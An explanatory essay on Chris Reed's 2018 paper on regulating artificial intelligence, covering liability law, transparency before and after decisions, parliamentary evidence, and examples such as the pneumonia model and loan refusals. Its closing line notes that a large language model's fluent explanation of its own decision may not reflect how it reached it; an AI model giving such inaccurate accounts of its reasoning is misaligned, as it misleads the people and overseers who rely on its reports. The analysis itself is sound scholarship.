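# Chris Reed's "How should we regulate artificial intelligence?" (2018)

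## What is Reed's paper, and what debate did it enter?

*How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018) is a twelve-page article by Chris Reed, professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, about the legal risks of handing human decisions to machines. Reed argued that it was too early for a general AI law, meaning one set of rules, or one regulator, for all uses of AI. He thought existing law could cope with most of the harm if the producers of AI systems could explain how those systems reach their decisions. He wanted lawmakers to insist on explanations in advance only where fundamental rights are at risk or the public needs reassurance about safety. He called this deliberate waiting "masterly inactivity".

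### The legal terms

A state can deal with a dangerous activity through regulation, liability, or both. Regulation sets rules for the activity, and officials enforce them whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, a food inspector can close a restaurant kitchen before any diner falls ill. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. For example, a diner who gets food poisoning can sue the restaurant. Much regulation is sectoral, which means it covers one field, such as medicine or road transport, whatever technology people use in it.

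Most claims over accidental injury rest on negligence. A pedestrian knocked down by a cyclist has to show that the cyclist failed to take reasonable care, for example by reading a phone while riding. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability in Europe largely works this way. Someone scalded when a new kettle bursts must show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The difference matters a good deal for AI because a negligence claim requires the victim to find out what somebody did wrong, and when a system has learned its behaviour from data, there may be no obvious mistake.

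Lawyers also distinguish controls that operate beforehand (ex ante), such as a driving test, from those that operate afterwards (ex post), such as a crash investigation. Reed applied this distinction to transparency, by which he meant explaining a decision so that the people who need the explanation can understand it. A bank's lending has ex ante transparency if the bank can tell customers before they apply what income and repayment record will get them a loan. If the bank can only work out after a refusal that two missed payments caused it, the lending has ex post transparency.

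A bank that lends by checklist can manage both, but one that lends by neural network may manage neither because of how the network learns. The network takes in an applicant's details as numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, transforms the sums and passes them to another layer that does the same, until the last layer produces a score. During training, a program compares the score with what past borrowers did and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the old loans. The result is a long table of weights that predicts well, but no single weight stands for "low income" or "missed payments", and the influence of each depends on the others.

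The statisticians Olhede and Wolfe (2018), in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, trace the problem to the model's purpose. An explanatory model starts from a rule simple enough to write down. A predictive model, such as a neural network, can use any pattern in the data that lowers its error. Their example is a hiring program that takes into account the font of a CV. The font may help the program to predict, but this might be only because men and women tend to choose different fonts. An employer who does not know what relationship the program has picked up cannot tell whether it is legitimate. A rejected applicant would learn nothing from being told, however accurately, that somebody trained a ten-layer neural network and judged it by its mean squared error. Olhede and Wolfe add that even an expert would find it hard to work out what had happened without the data behind the output.

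### Reed's earlier work

Reed came to AI late in a long career in computer law. He joined Queen Mary's Centre for Commercial Law Studies in 1987, and according to his Queen Mary University of London profile page, *Professor Chris Reed*, research he took part in led to the European Union's directives on electronic signatures and electronic commerce. Lilian Edwards, a fellow internet lawyer who reviewed his work for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, ranked him among Europe's leading researchers on the commercial and practical side of the field. She wrote that he later turned from helping to draft and criticise such laws to developing a theory of how to make them. On his blog, Reed (2009) described the theme of this project as the mistakes "we" had made in the law of online activities and how to fix them.

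The best-known product was *How to Make Bad Law* (Reed, 2010), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, which argued that lawmakers dealing with computers and communications had become too precise. They wrote checklists where they should have written principles, and people ended up ticking boxes, avoiding the regulated activity or openly disobeying. A short version that he wrote for the Society for Computers and Law, SCL's *How To Make Bad Law* (2010), uses the example of electronic signatures, a subject on which his earlier research had contributed to legislation. The 1999 directive was meant to give certain electronic signatures the same legal force as ink on paper. To qualify, a signature had to meet thirty requirements: four elements of a definition, ten items of data in a certificate, twelve requirements for the firm that issued the certificate and four for the device that made the signature.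 Anyone who wanted to rely on one therefore needed a lawyer to say which items mattered, a technical expert to check them and then the lawyer again to judge whether a court would believe the expert. Reed concluded that the directive had done almost nothing to encourage electronic signatures, because businesses found other ways to deal with each other.

In another of his cases, Britain's financial regulator tried in 2003 to apply the EU's electronic money rules to mobile phone companies. Authorised issuers of electronic money could not also run a phone service, so complying would have put the companies out of business. The companies defied the regulator, and it backed down.

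Reed's 2010 article supports the 2018 paper's case against legislating too early, but only indirectly. The 2010 article objected to overly precise law and proposed a different style of drafting. In it, Reed rewrote the core duties of data protection law in three short sections, which told people to use, disclose and store personal data only in ways they reasonably believed would respect the data protection principles. Somebody could accept all of this and still want a general AI law straight away, as long as it was short and broad. The argument bears on timing because lawmakers who write detailed rules for a new technology can address only the uncertainties they already know about, so the less they know, the worse the details will age. The article's cases are also not a fair sample of technology law, since Reed picked them to illustrate failure. He did give one example of precision that works,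 the American procedure for disputed copyright notices, which tells a website host exactly what to do when a customer insists that the material is lawful. The European rule gave no such guidance, so a sensible host would take the material down to be safe.

Edwards's review dealt with a companion article on whether the same legal principles should govern an activity online and offline. Reed favoured "functional" equivalence, in which the online rule may differ from the offline one as long as it produces the same result. Edwards pointed out that the offline equivalent can be hard to identify. A search engine might be a utility, a distributor or a publisher, and different rules apply to each. Applying existing law to AI raises the same problem, because a program that reads X-rays could count as equipment or as something closer to a second doctor.

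### From working paper to publication

Reed's work on machine learning began in the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, a collaboration between Queen Mary's Cloud Legal Project, the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. *Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre Third Annual Symposium* (2016), the Centre for Science and Policy's notice for a meeting in Cambridge that September, describes the research centre as independent and funded by charitable donations from Microsoft. The programme included the question of what liability issues arise when machines make decisions instead of people. The following month, Reed, Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva released a working paper, *Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability: Legal Liability for Machine Learning*, and the 2018 article builds on it. The article also came out of the research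 centre, and in it Reed acknowledges Microsoft's support and states that the views are his own.

Reed's article came out of a discussion meeting at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 30 and 31 October 2017. The organisers' slides, available online from the Newton Gateway, list "Machine Learning and the Law" as the first of four sessions and Reed as a confirmed speaker. In *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*, the Jean Golding Institute's account of the two days, the data scientist Bobby Stuijfzand recalled that much of the first day's talk concerned black boxes, systems whose decisions nobody can trace. If a self-driving car kills someone and it is unclear why the car drove as it did, who is liable? One speaker asked, "if something is not testable, can it be contestable?"

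*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted Reed's article on 29 April 2018 and published it online that August, in an issue drawn from the meeting. Between those dates, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, including its rules on decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. *Governing artificial intelligence* (Cath, 2018) introduces a separate theme issue that the journal published later that year, which does not include Reed's article.

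### The debate of 2016 to 2018

When Reed and his co-authors wrote their working paper, very little law dealt specifically with AI. Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, described a regulatory vacuum in the United States in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). The only exceptions were a few states' laws on autonomous vehicles and drones. He wanted a new federal agency to fill the gap.

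His agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A developer who wanted a certificate would submit the complete source code and the results of safety tests, and the agency would then run its own tests. The incentive to apply came from liability. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, but liability for an uncertified system would be strict, and the victim could recover the whole sum from any company in the chain of development, sale and operation. If an uncertified delivery robot broke a pedestrian's leg, for example, the pedestrian could claim everything from the shop that sold it without proving that the shop was careless, and the shop would have to pursue the manufacturer for its share. If the companies behind a certified system had gone bankrupt, a fund run by the agency would pay.

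Scherer did not trust the courts to manage without such an agency. Judges can act only after harm has occurred. They see one case at a time, and lawyers choose cases that pay, which may not be those involving the greatest danger. But he acknowledged that agencies have weaknesses too. Experts in current AI may be poor judges of future AI, and a rule can take so long to make that the product is obsolete by the time it applies. He could offer no definition of AI, and left the agency to write one and the legislature to ratify it. He also conceded that if AI continued to develop gradually, the ordinary law of compensation for injury might be enough. Reed reached a similar conclusion, and much of their disagreement was over how fast AI would develop and what a legislature should do when it cannot tell.

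In Europe, the push for new law came from politicians. In January 2017, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs issued a report on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, with the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux as rapporteur. The committee asked the European Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots. It also suggested a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance like that for cars, and a fund to cover uninsured damage. It left the Commission to choose between strict liability and an approach focused on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. The suggestion that drew the most attention was to create, in the long term, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they caused. Reed instead started with existing schemes that place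 responsibility on people and companies.

The full Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution based on the report that February, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The report was also narrower than its reputation suggests, because the committee's definition of a smart robot required some physical form. A program that scores loan applications would not have counted, although such software was already making decisions about people's lives.

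The Royal Society took a different view in *Machine learning*, a report published in April 2017, six months before the discussion meeting. It concluded that it was "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se" and that questions about particular uses should go to the sector concerned. It acknowledged that some sectors had regulators who could handle these questions, but others might not. It made an exception for data, for which it wanted a new overarching framework covering where data comes from and what people use it for.

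Like the Royal Society, *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, took this view, endorsing the consensus of a Stanford University study panel that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided" because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary so much between uses. Scherer had faced the same problem of definition and had left it to his proposed agency to solve.

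Reed's article is closest to the Royal Society's position, and he too allowed for new regulation where existing law clearly could not deal with a risk. But sending a question to the right sector does not settle it, because a medical regulator or a judge in a road accident case may know the field thoroughly and still have no idea why the machine acted as it did. Reed therefore defended existing law on the condition that producers be able to explain their systems' decisions well enough for existing courts and regulators to do their work.

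## Why did Reed prefer existing law to a general law on AI?

Reed opposed a general AI law for three reasons. Parliament cannot tell a regulator which risks to control while nobody knows what the risks are. Lawmakers have a poor record of regulating technology in advance. And a single regime covering both driverless cars and smart refrigerators would be impossibly broad.

Reed had already defended much of this in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 17 October 2017, two weeks before the Royal Society meeting. The transcript is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. He testified alongside Karen Yeung, a law professor at King's College London who studies regulation, and Jeremy Barnett, a barrister who practises in the same field. Both wanted a larger role for the state than Reed did.

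### Unknown risks

Reed expected AI to create risks whose consequences nobody could foresee, which makes it hard to write a regulator's mandate. Parliament can tell food inspectors to prevent poisoning because it knows how food poisons people. For AI, Parliament could list specific dangers, but the list would probably be wrong. If it instead gave a vague instruction to prevent harm, officials would have to decide for themselves what to forbid.

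But people may get hurt while lawmakers wait to understand a risk. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. The paper recommends giving officials the resources to act early and updating the rules as conditions change.

A mandate also does not have to list every danger. Since 1974, British employers have had a general duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors apply it to machines that did not exist when Parliament created it. Barnett cited the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces that duty, as an example of what a powerful regulator can achieve. Ignorance of the risks is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but a much weaker reason not to have an agency that collects accident reports and inspects dangerous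 systems, since that is one way to find out what the risks are.

Unforeseeable risks are a problem for Reed's alternative too. Courts award damages for negligence only if a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. Yeung told the committee that when a system keeps learning, even its developer may be unable to foresee its decisions. The developer might then escape liability and leave the victim without compensation, which she called a "responsibility gap". For physical injuries the gap is probably smaller than she implied, because English courts do not require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. Anybody who builds a self-driving car can foresee that it might hit someone. The gap is more worrying when the kind of harm is new.

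Barnett thought existing law was "holding the line". His example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost about $450 million in half an hour. Investigators blamed inadequate testing, which was an identifiable human failure. But Knight's program had not learned its behaviour from data. The firm had failed to install new code on one of its servers, and this set off an old function that nobody meant to use. The case is therefore weak evidence of how existing law would handle a system that was properly tested but still learned to do something harmful. Barnett himself expected trouble when trading systems began to interact with one another.

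### The record of early regulation

Reed told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that he could think of only one attempt to regulate technology in advance that had really worked, the EU's electronic commerce directive. He said the directive mostly made it easier for people to do things they were already doing. His own research had contributed to that directive and to the one on electronic signatures, which he had used as an example of failure.

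Later in the session, a peer asked whether Britain could lead the world in regulating algorithms. Reed said it could, and noted that the law on the most complex kind of electronic signature came from a model that Utah devised on its own in the 1990s. Other governments copied it because Utah seemed to know how to regulate the subject. Given what Reed thought of the European version, the example supports his caution more than it supports leading the world, because other countries may copy the mistakes of one that legislates early.

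*Shaping new norms for AI* gives an older example, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked sixty yards ahead with a red flag. It stayed in force for 31 years. The Act supports Reed's view, but lawmakers in 1865 had heavy steam engines in mind, for which walking pace may have seemed reasonable. Much of the damage came from keeping the rule after the vehicles had changed. A law that expired after five years unless Parliament renewed it would have avoided most of that damage.

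There are also better precedents for early regulation. Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, asked Reed whether the one success he had in mind was the Warnock committee. That committee's 1984 report led Parliament to create a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research while both were fairly new, and the authority still operates. Reed answered only that he had been thinking of the directive. The Warnock example counts against waiting, but the regulator it led to covers a single field, which is the kind of regulation Reed preferred.

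### Cars and refrigerators

Reed thought a general law on algorithms would cover things that need no law, such as a smart fridge that plans its owner's diet. He told the committee that if the fridge served him too much tofu and quinoa, he could turn it off. A general law would also duplicate controls on activities that officials already supervise. Financial regulators, for example, control trading firms and therefore indirectly control the algorithms those firms use.

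Lord Levene, a former chairman of the Lloyd's insurance market, replied that a fridge was suspected of starting the fire at Grenfell Tower, which had killed 72 people four months earlier. Reed answered that the fridge apparently had no AI, that electrical safety rules already covered such appliances, and that AI would probably not add much to the danger of fire. This is a good defence of sectoral regulation, because the fire risk comes from the wiring and insulation, which the people who write electrical standards understand far better than an AI regulator would.

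A general law can have different rules for different risks, so the fridge example shows only that identical rules for all AI would be silly. Barnett proposed one regulator for all algorithms, which would regulate financial trading heavily and education lightly. Reed also wanted the rules to depend on the risk. He pointed out that the state regulates financial markets heavily, because he could lose his life savings there, and eBay lightly, because he could lose only a few pounds. A legislature could write such a scale into a general law, as the EU later did in its AI Act.

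So Reed and Barnett disagreed mainly about who should apply the scale. A medical regulator understands medicine, but a single AI regulator would be more likely to notice when the same software fault appeared in both hospitals and banks. The single regulator would, however, need a definition of AI and enough staff who understood each field.

The sectoral approach also leaves gaps where no regulator is responsible. Reed admitted some concern about how Facebook and Google chose what he saw, and he wanted more control over it. But he thought regulating private conversation on social networks was intractable, more because of the activity than the technology. Yeung thought the government had a responsibility to do something.

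### How existing law assigns liability

Reed wanted to work step by step within the schemes that already make people responsible for harm. He told the committee that the law applies to humans and how they use technology, so a court can always look for a person behind the algorithm. When asked whether existing mechanisms were enough, he said they would always work because the court would find somebody liable or not liable.

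This is true, but it gives victims very little assurance, because a court also answers the question when it dismisses a claim for lack of evidence. Reed acknowledged that evidence was the weak point. Lawyers might need to find out from designers in another country how the AI worked, which would make a case slow, difficult and "horribly expensive".

Reed's article cites cases that show how existing law could apply to AI. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to its consumers. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), investors sued a company's auditors over misleading accounts and lost. The judges considered whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were closely enough connected,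 and whether it was fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. The Supreme Court clarified in 2018 that judges should normally start from established duties and extend them by analogy, without working through those three questions every time. A duty of care is therefore easy to establish when a machine physically injures someone, but harder when someone loses money by relying on its advice.

Strict liability is just as old. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built above disused mine shafts, and the water burst through into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Statutes now impose strict liability on people who keep dangerous species of animal, on aircraft owners for damage on the ground, and on the operators of nuclear sites. These statutes show that Parliament can make whoever runs a particular dangerous activity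 liable for the harm it causes, without regulating everything that uses the same technology.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 is broader. It makes producers strictly liable for injuries, and for some damage to private property, caused by defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

### A pedestrian and an automated car

Suppose an automated car is driving through a town on a wet evening. A woman steps onto a crossing, the software wrongly classifies her as a reflection, and the car hits her and breaks her leg.

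She could sue the man in the driver's seat for negligence. But if the manufacturer had told him that he could safely read his emails, a court might find that he had done nothing wrong. The manufacturer also owed her a duty of care, but she would have to show how it breached that duty, perhaps by training the software on too few pictures of wet roads. She would then have to prove that better training would have prevented the accident. The evidence is in the car's logs and the manufacturer's records, and her lawyers would need experts to interpret it. Those experts might cost more than a claim for a broken leg is worth.

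*Rylands v Fletcher* would not help her, because it concerns dangerous things that escape from somebody's land and does not cover personal injury. The 1987 Act looks more promising, because she would not have to prove that anybody was careless. But it is unclear what safety people are entitled to expect from an automated car. If the standard is a careful human driver, a car that hits a woman on a crossing looks defective. If the standard is the model's overall safety record, the manufacturer can reply that its cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a defence under the Act. And if the fault arrived in a software update after the sale, the two sides might dispute whether the update was a product.

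Reed's solution for cars was to make the insurer pay. He told the committee about a bill under which an injured person would not have to prove fault, and the insurer could then argue with anyone else it thought responsible. That bill lapsed before the 2017 general election, but its successor became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The legal scholar James Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant British development on liability for automated vehicles. The Act's liability rules came into force in Great Britain on 21 April 2021.

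Under the Act, the woman would only have to show that an insured automated car caused the accident while driving itself. Her damages would be reduced if she had also been careless. The insurer would pay her, then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The difficult questions about training data and defects would remain, but the two companies, which have lawyers and engineers, would argue about them after she had received her compensation.

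She owes this good outcome to Parliament, which legislated for one technology before the cars were in ordinary use. Her case would have been much harder to win under the older law. She would even be better off than someone hit by an ordinary car, who still has to prove that the driver was negligent. The example supports Reed's preference for fixing the law one sector at a time, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that lawmakers rarely do well when they act early.

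### Where Reed would regulate

Reed accepted that some activities, though only a few, need regulation up front. His clearest examples were cars and medical diagnosis. He told the committee that society already controls the technology used in both, and would not allow a machine to replace a human until it was convinced that the machine was safer. Even a safer machine will sometimes injure people, and to compensate them he suggested a no-fault scheme like New Zealand's, which pays for accidental injuries regardless of who was to blame.

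Reed found discrimination much more difficult than physical injury. A woman with a broken leg knows she has been hurt, but an applicant whom a lending program rejects because of her sex may never find out why. Even if she does, money paid years later does not give her the house she wanted to buy. He was therefore willing to demand explanations in advance where fundamental rights were at stake.

The exceptions for transport, medicine and decisions affecting people's rights include many of the uses of AI that worried people in 2018, and finance already had its own regulators. The phrase "masterly inactivity" therefore makes Reed sound more opposed to regulation than he was.

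The Lords committee reported in April 2018 that it was not "currently clear" whether existing liability law would be sufficient, as the New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018) recorded. The peers repeated Reed's warning about slow, expensive litigation over designers in other countries, but did not share his confidence in existing law. They recommended that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, examine the question, as Yeung had asked at the end of her evidence.

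### Liability law since 2018

Soyer and Tettenborn later went further than Reed. In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (2023), they recommended strict liability when AI kills or injures someone and a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation. The pedestrian would not need a separate statute about cars, but someone whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster would still have to prove fault. This would be simpler for injured people, but it brings back the problem of defining AI. If two patients suffered the same overdose from two different infusion pumps, their rights might depend on whether each pump's software counted as AI.

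The EU tried to make both kinds of claim easier. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

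The EU did pass a revised product liability directive. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. This is close to what Reed wanted, since the EU adapted an existing scheme and dropped the one written specially for AI.

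In Britain, the strongest endorsement of his view came in July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, issued a statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the group concluded that existing principles were sufficient and that negligence would remain the main basis for claims by people without a contract. The statement does not bind any court.

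The Taskforce gave the example of a hospital trust whose diagnostic AI is defective. The trust cannot escape liability to the patient by blaming the developer. Like the car insurer, it pays the injured person first, and it can then seek a contribution from the developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce also concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

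Proving what caused the harm remains a problem, and the Law Gazette reported that the Taskforce expected possible "liability gaps" in this area. Mills & Reeve describe two of the Taskforce's answers. Experts could run the system again with different inputs to see what changes its output. Courts could also extend the approach they took in *Fairchild*, a case about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure was responsible, so the judges held that it was enough for an employer's breach of duty to have materially increased the risk. But a claimant still has to prove that breach, so *Fairchild* would not help the pedestrian if she could not show that the engineers had done anything wrong.

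The Taskforce also thought that the 1987 Act probably does not cover pure software, which includes most chatbots. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for a review, describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because AI can be opaque even to its developers, and partly because the Act tests for a defect at the time of supply, while some systems keep changing afterwards. The two views are broadly compatible, because the Taskforce was describing current law and the Law Commission is considering how to improve it.

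On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission opened a consultation on its provisional proposals, which its *Product liability* page summarises. The Act would cover software and AI systems, including downloads. Where evidence was exceptionally difficult to obtain, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. Under that rule, the manufacturer would probably lose if it could not explain why the car hit the woman on the crossing.

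The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027. It has also provisionally proposed a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm and letting people claim for destroyed or corrupted data. If a bank's program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person will usually have suffered neither, and would still have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

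## How much explanation should the law demand, and when?

Reed thought the amount of explanation the law demands should depend on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to compensate people harmed by a wrong decision, ex post transparency is enough, because a court only needs to know how that one decision was made. Reed limited ex ante transparency to cases involving fundamental rights or public safety because nobody can say in advance how a neural network will treat every case. A law that required ex ante transparency might therefore amount to a ban on neural networks, even if Parliament did not intend one.

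### The Lords' demand for a full explanation

The peers who took evidence from Reed wanted much more explanation. In paragraph 105 of the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), they called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". They accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks until the networks' decisions could be explained.

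Reed thought this went too far. He had told the committee that people could accept a lack of transparency in advance if society benefited greatly and those who lost out could be compensated. He also warned that requiring explanations for every decision in advance would limit how well a system could learn from its mistakes. Suppose a program gives good tax advice but nobody can explain how it works. Its owner would have to withdraw it under paragraph 105, because bad tax advice can ruin someone. Reed's rule would let the owner sell it but require them to pay for the losses it caused.

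The two sides are closer on medicine and transport, where Reed also wanted reassurance before use. But if applied strictly, his demand for ex ante transparency would keep automated cars off the road, because they use neural networks to recognise pedestrians. He returned to this problem in 2021.

It is also unclear what the peers meant by "full and satisfactory". Six paragraphs earlier, they said that full technical transparency was difficult or even impossible for some systems, and often unhelpful. An explanation full enough for an engineer would not satisfy most patients. Olhede and Wolfe suggest that the standard should depend on the decision. People trust engines and medicines that meet safety and performance standards without fully understanding them, but someone refused a mortgage or parole probably deserves more explanation.

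### The pneumonia study

One of Reed's examples shows why good test results may not be enough reassurance. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

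In the data, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send asthmatics home would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight. This model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

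Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Compensation would have done little for a patient who died at home, so the case supports Reed's exception for safety.

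The example is less helpful to Reed's claim that ex ante transparency would be costly. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the rest, using 46 facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. Their readable model draws a separate curve for each fact, showing how much it raises or lowers the patient's risk score. It also includes ten pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model adds these effects together and converts the total into a probability of dying. A total of −2.2, for example, means a 10% chance. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that chance to at least about 23%.

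The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression scored 0.843, two opaque methods scored 0.846 and 0.849, and the readable model scored 0.858. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would put them at roughly 0.86. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model scored within 0.001 of the best opaque method.

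So on these two tasks, doctors could have had a model they could read with almost no loss of accuracy. In the 1990s, rejecting the neural network meant accepting much worse predictions, because on another of the project's datasets it scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77.

The 2015 result probably applies to many loan decisions too, because the person reading the curves can understand income and missed payments, just as they can age and temperature. It applies less well to a car's camera, because an engineer would learn almost nothing about why the car braked from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. Reed's worry about banning neural networks is therefore much more serious for cars than for lending.

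Even when a model is readable, a person has to judge what it shows. The 2015 model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive treatment, but they could not confirm this from the model because it records only correlations.

### FLARM and the difference between secrecy and opacity

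Reed's contrasting example is FLARM, a collision warning system used mainly in gliders and light aircraft. Each unit finds its own position by satellite, predicts its flight path and broadcasts the prediction by radio. If another equipped aircraft is on a dangerous course, the unit warns the pilot. FLARM is proprietary and closed, but pilots rely on it. This looks like evidence that people will accept a safety device without an explanation.

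Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, drew a distinction in 2016 that weakens this evidence. Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret, and others because of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021, *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*). FLARM is secret, but its engineers know how it works and could explain it to an accident investigator in confidence. The owner of a neural network could give the investigator every weight, and the investigator might still not know why the network made its decision.

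FLARM shows that pilots will trust a device that somebody else understands, but not that they would trust one that nobody understands. FLARM also only gives warnings, so the pilot can keep looking out of the window.

The remedies also differ, since a court can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, but technical opacity requires better tools or a simpler model. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, worry that lawmakers have confused the two. If the law requires only explanations, the company decides what to reveal, and outsiders cannot check whether its account is accurate. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told victims who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. These families needed to see the data about them before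 an explanation could help them much.

### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula: 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 2 × missed payments. The pass mark is 14. A woman who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment scores 15 − 2 = 13, so the lender refuses her.

If the lender has logged her details and kept the same version of the program, an investigator can run the decision again to check whether she scored 13, and can use the log to check whether somebody mistyped her income. The investigator can also look for counterfactuals, which are changes to the details that would have produced a different result. She would have passed with an income of £32,000, scoring 14, or with no missed payments, scoring 15. Knowing this, she could aim for the higher income, and she has a reason to check her credit record for the missed payment.

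An expert who cannot see the formula can try to reverse-engineer an explanation by submitting invented applications. People with no missed payments start to pass at an income of £28,000, those with one at £32,000 and those with two at £36,000. The expert can conclude that each missed payment has the same effect as earning £4,000 less. A neural network is rarely this regular, so an approximation that works for one applicant may be wrong for another.

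American lenders have faced this problem in practice. A 1970s law requires them to give applicants they refuse the specific, principal reasons. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that the consumer finance regulator warned in 2022 that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. He adds that the rules may lead lenders to favour models that are easier to interpret. This blurs Reed's distinction, because a lender that must give accurate reasons after a refusal has to consider explanations before choosing a model.

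Rerunning a decision does not always work. If the lender has updated the model since the refusal and deleted the old version, the investigator will be testing a different one. The same problem arises with a model that keeps learning from new applicants, unless the lender saves copies. Other models, including most chatbots, choose partly at random among likely outputs, so the same question can get different answers. If such a model refuses the woman in 70 out of 100 reruns, the investigator has learned that refusal was likely, but not why it happened on the day she applied. Saving the random numbers along with the inputs would help, although large models can still give slightly different results on different hardware.

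Olhede and Wolfe raise a harder objection, which is that when a system uses a lot of data, many of the attributes rise and fall together, and this can hide the factor that decided the case. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network that uses income, savings, rent, credit limit and the average income in the applicant's postcode. The woman again scores 13. Raising any one of these to the level of a richer applicant adds only 0.4, so an investigator who changes them one at a time will find that none changes the decision. Raising all five together adds 2, and she passes. Testing one factor at a time may also be unreliable, because it creates applicants unlike anyone in the training data, such as a person with a high income and a very low credit limit.

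Olhede and Wolfe suggest that technical standards may be needed for this kind of analysis. A court might not need to separate the five factors to decide a claim that the lender used bad data, but it might for a discrimination claim if the postcode was standing in for ethnicity. Lenders also cannot solve this by deleting sensitive information because, as Olhede and Wolfe point out, nobody can correct for the bias without it.

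As Reed recognised, none of these methods helps someone who does not suspect that anything went wrong. *Transparency*, a chapter of the book *We, the Robots?*, therefore recommends impact assessments, audits and an ombudsperson as well as explanations after the event.

### Explanations from large language models

A large language model can produce a fluent explanation of its own decision, but that explanation is just more output and may have little to do with how the model reached the decision.

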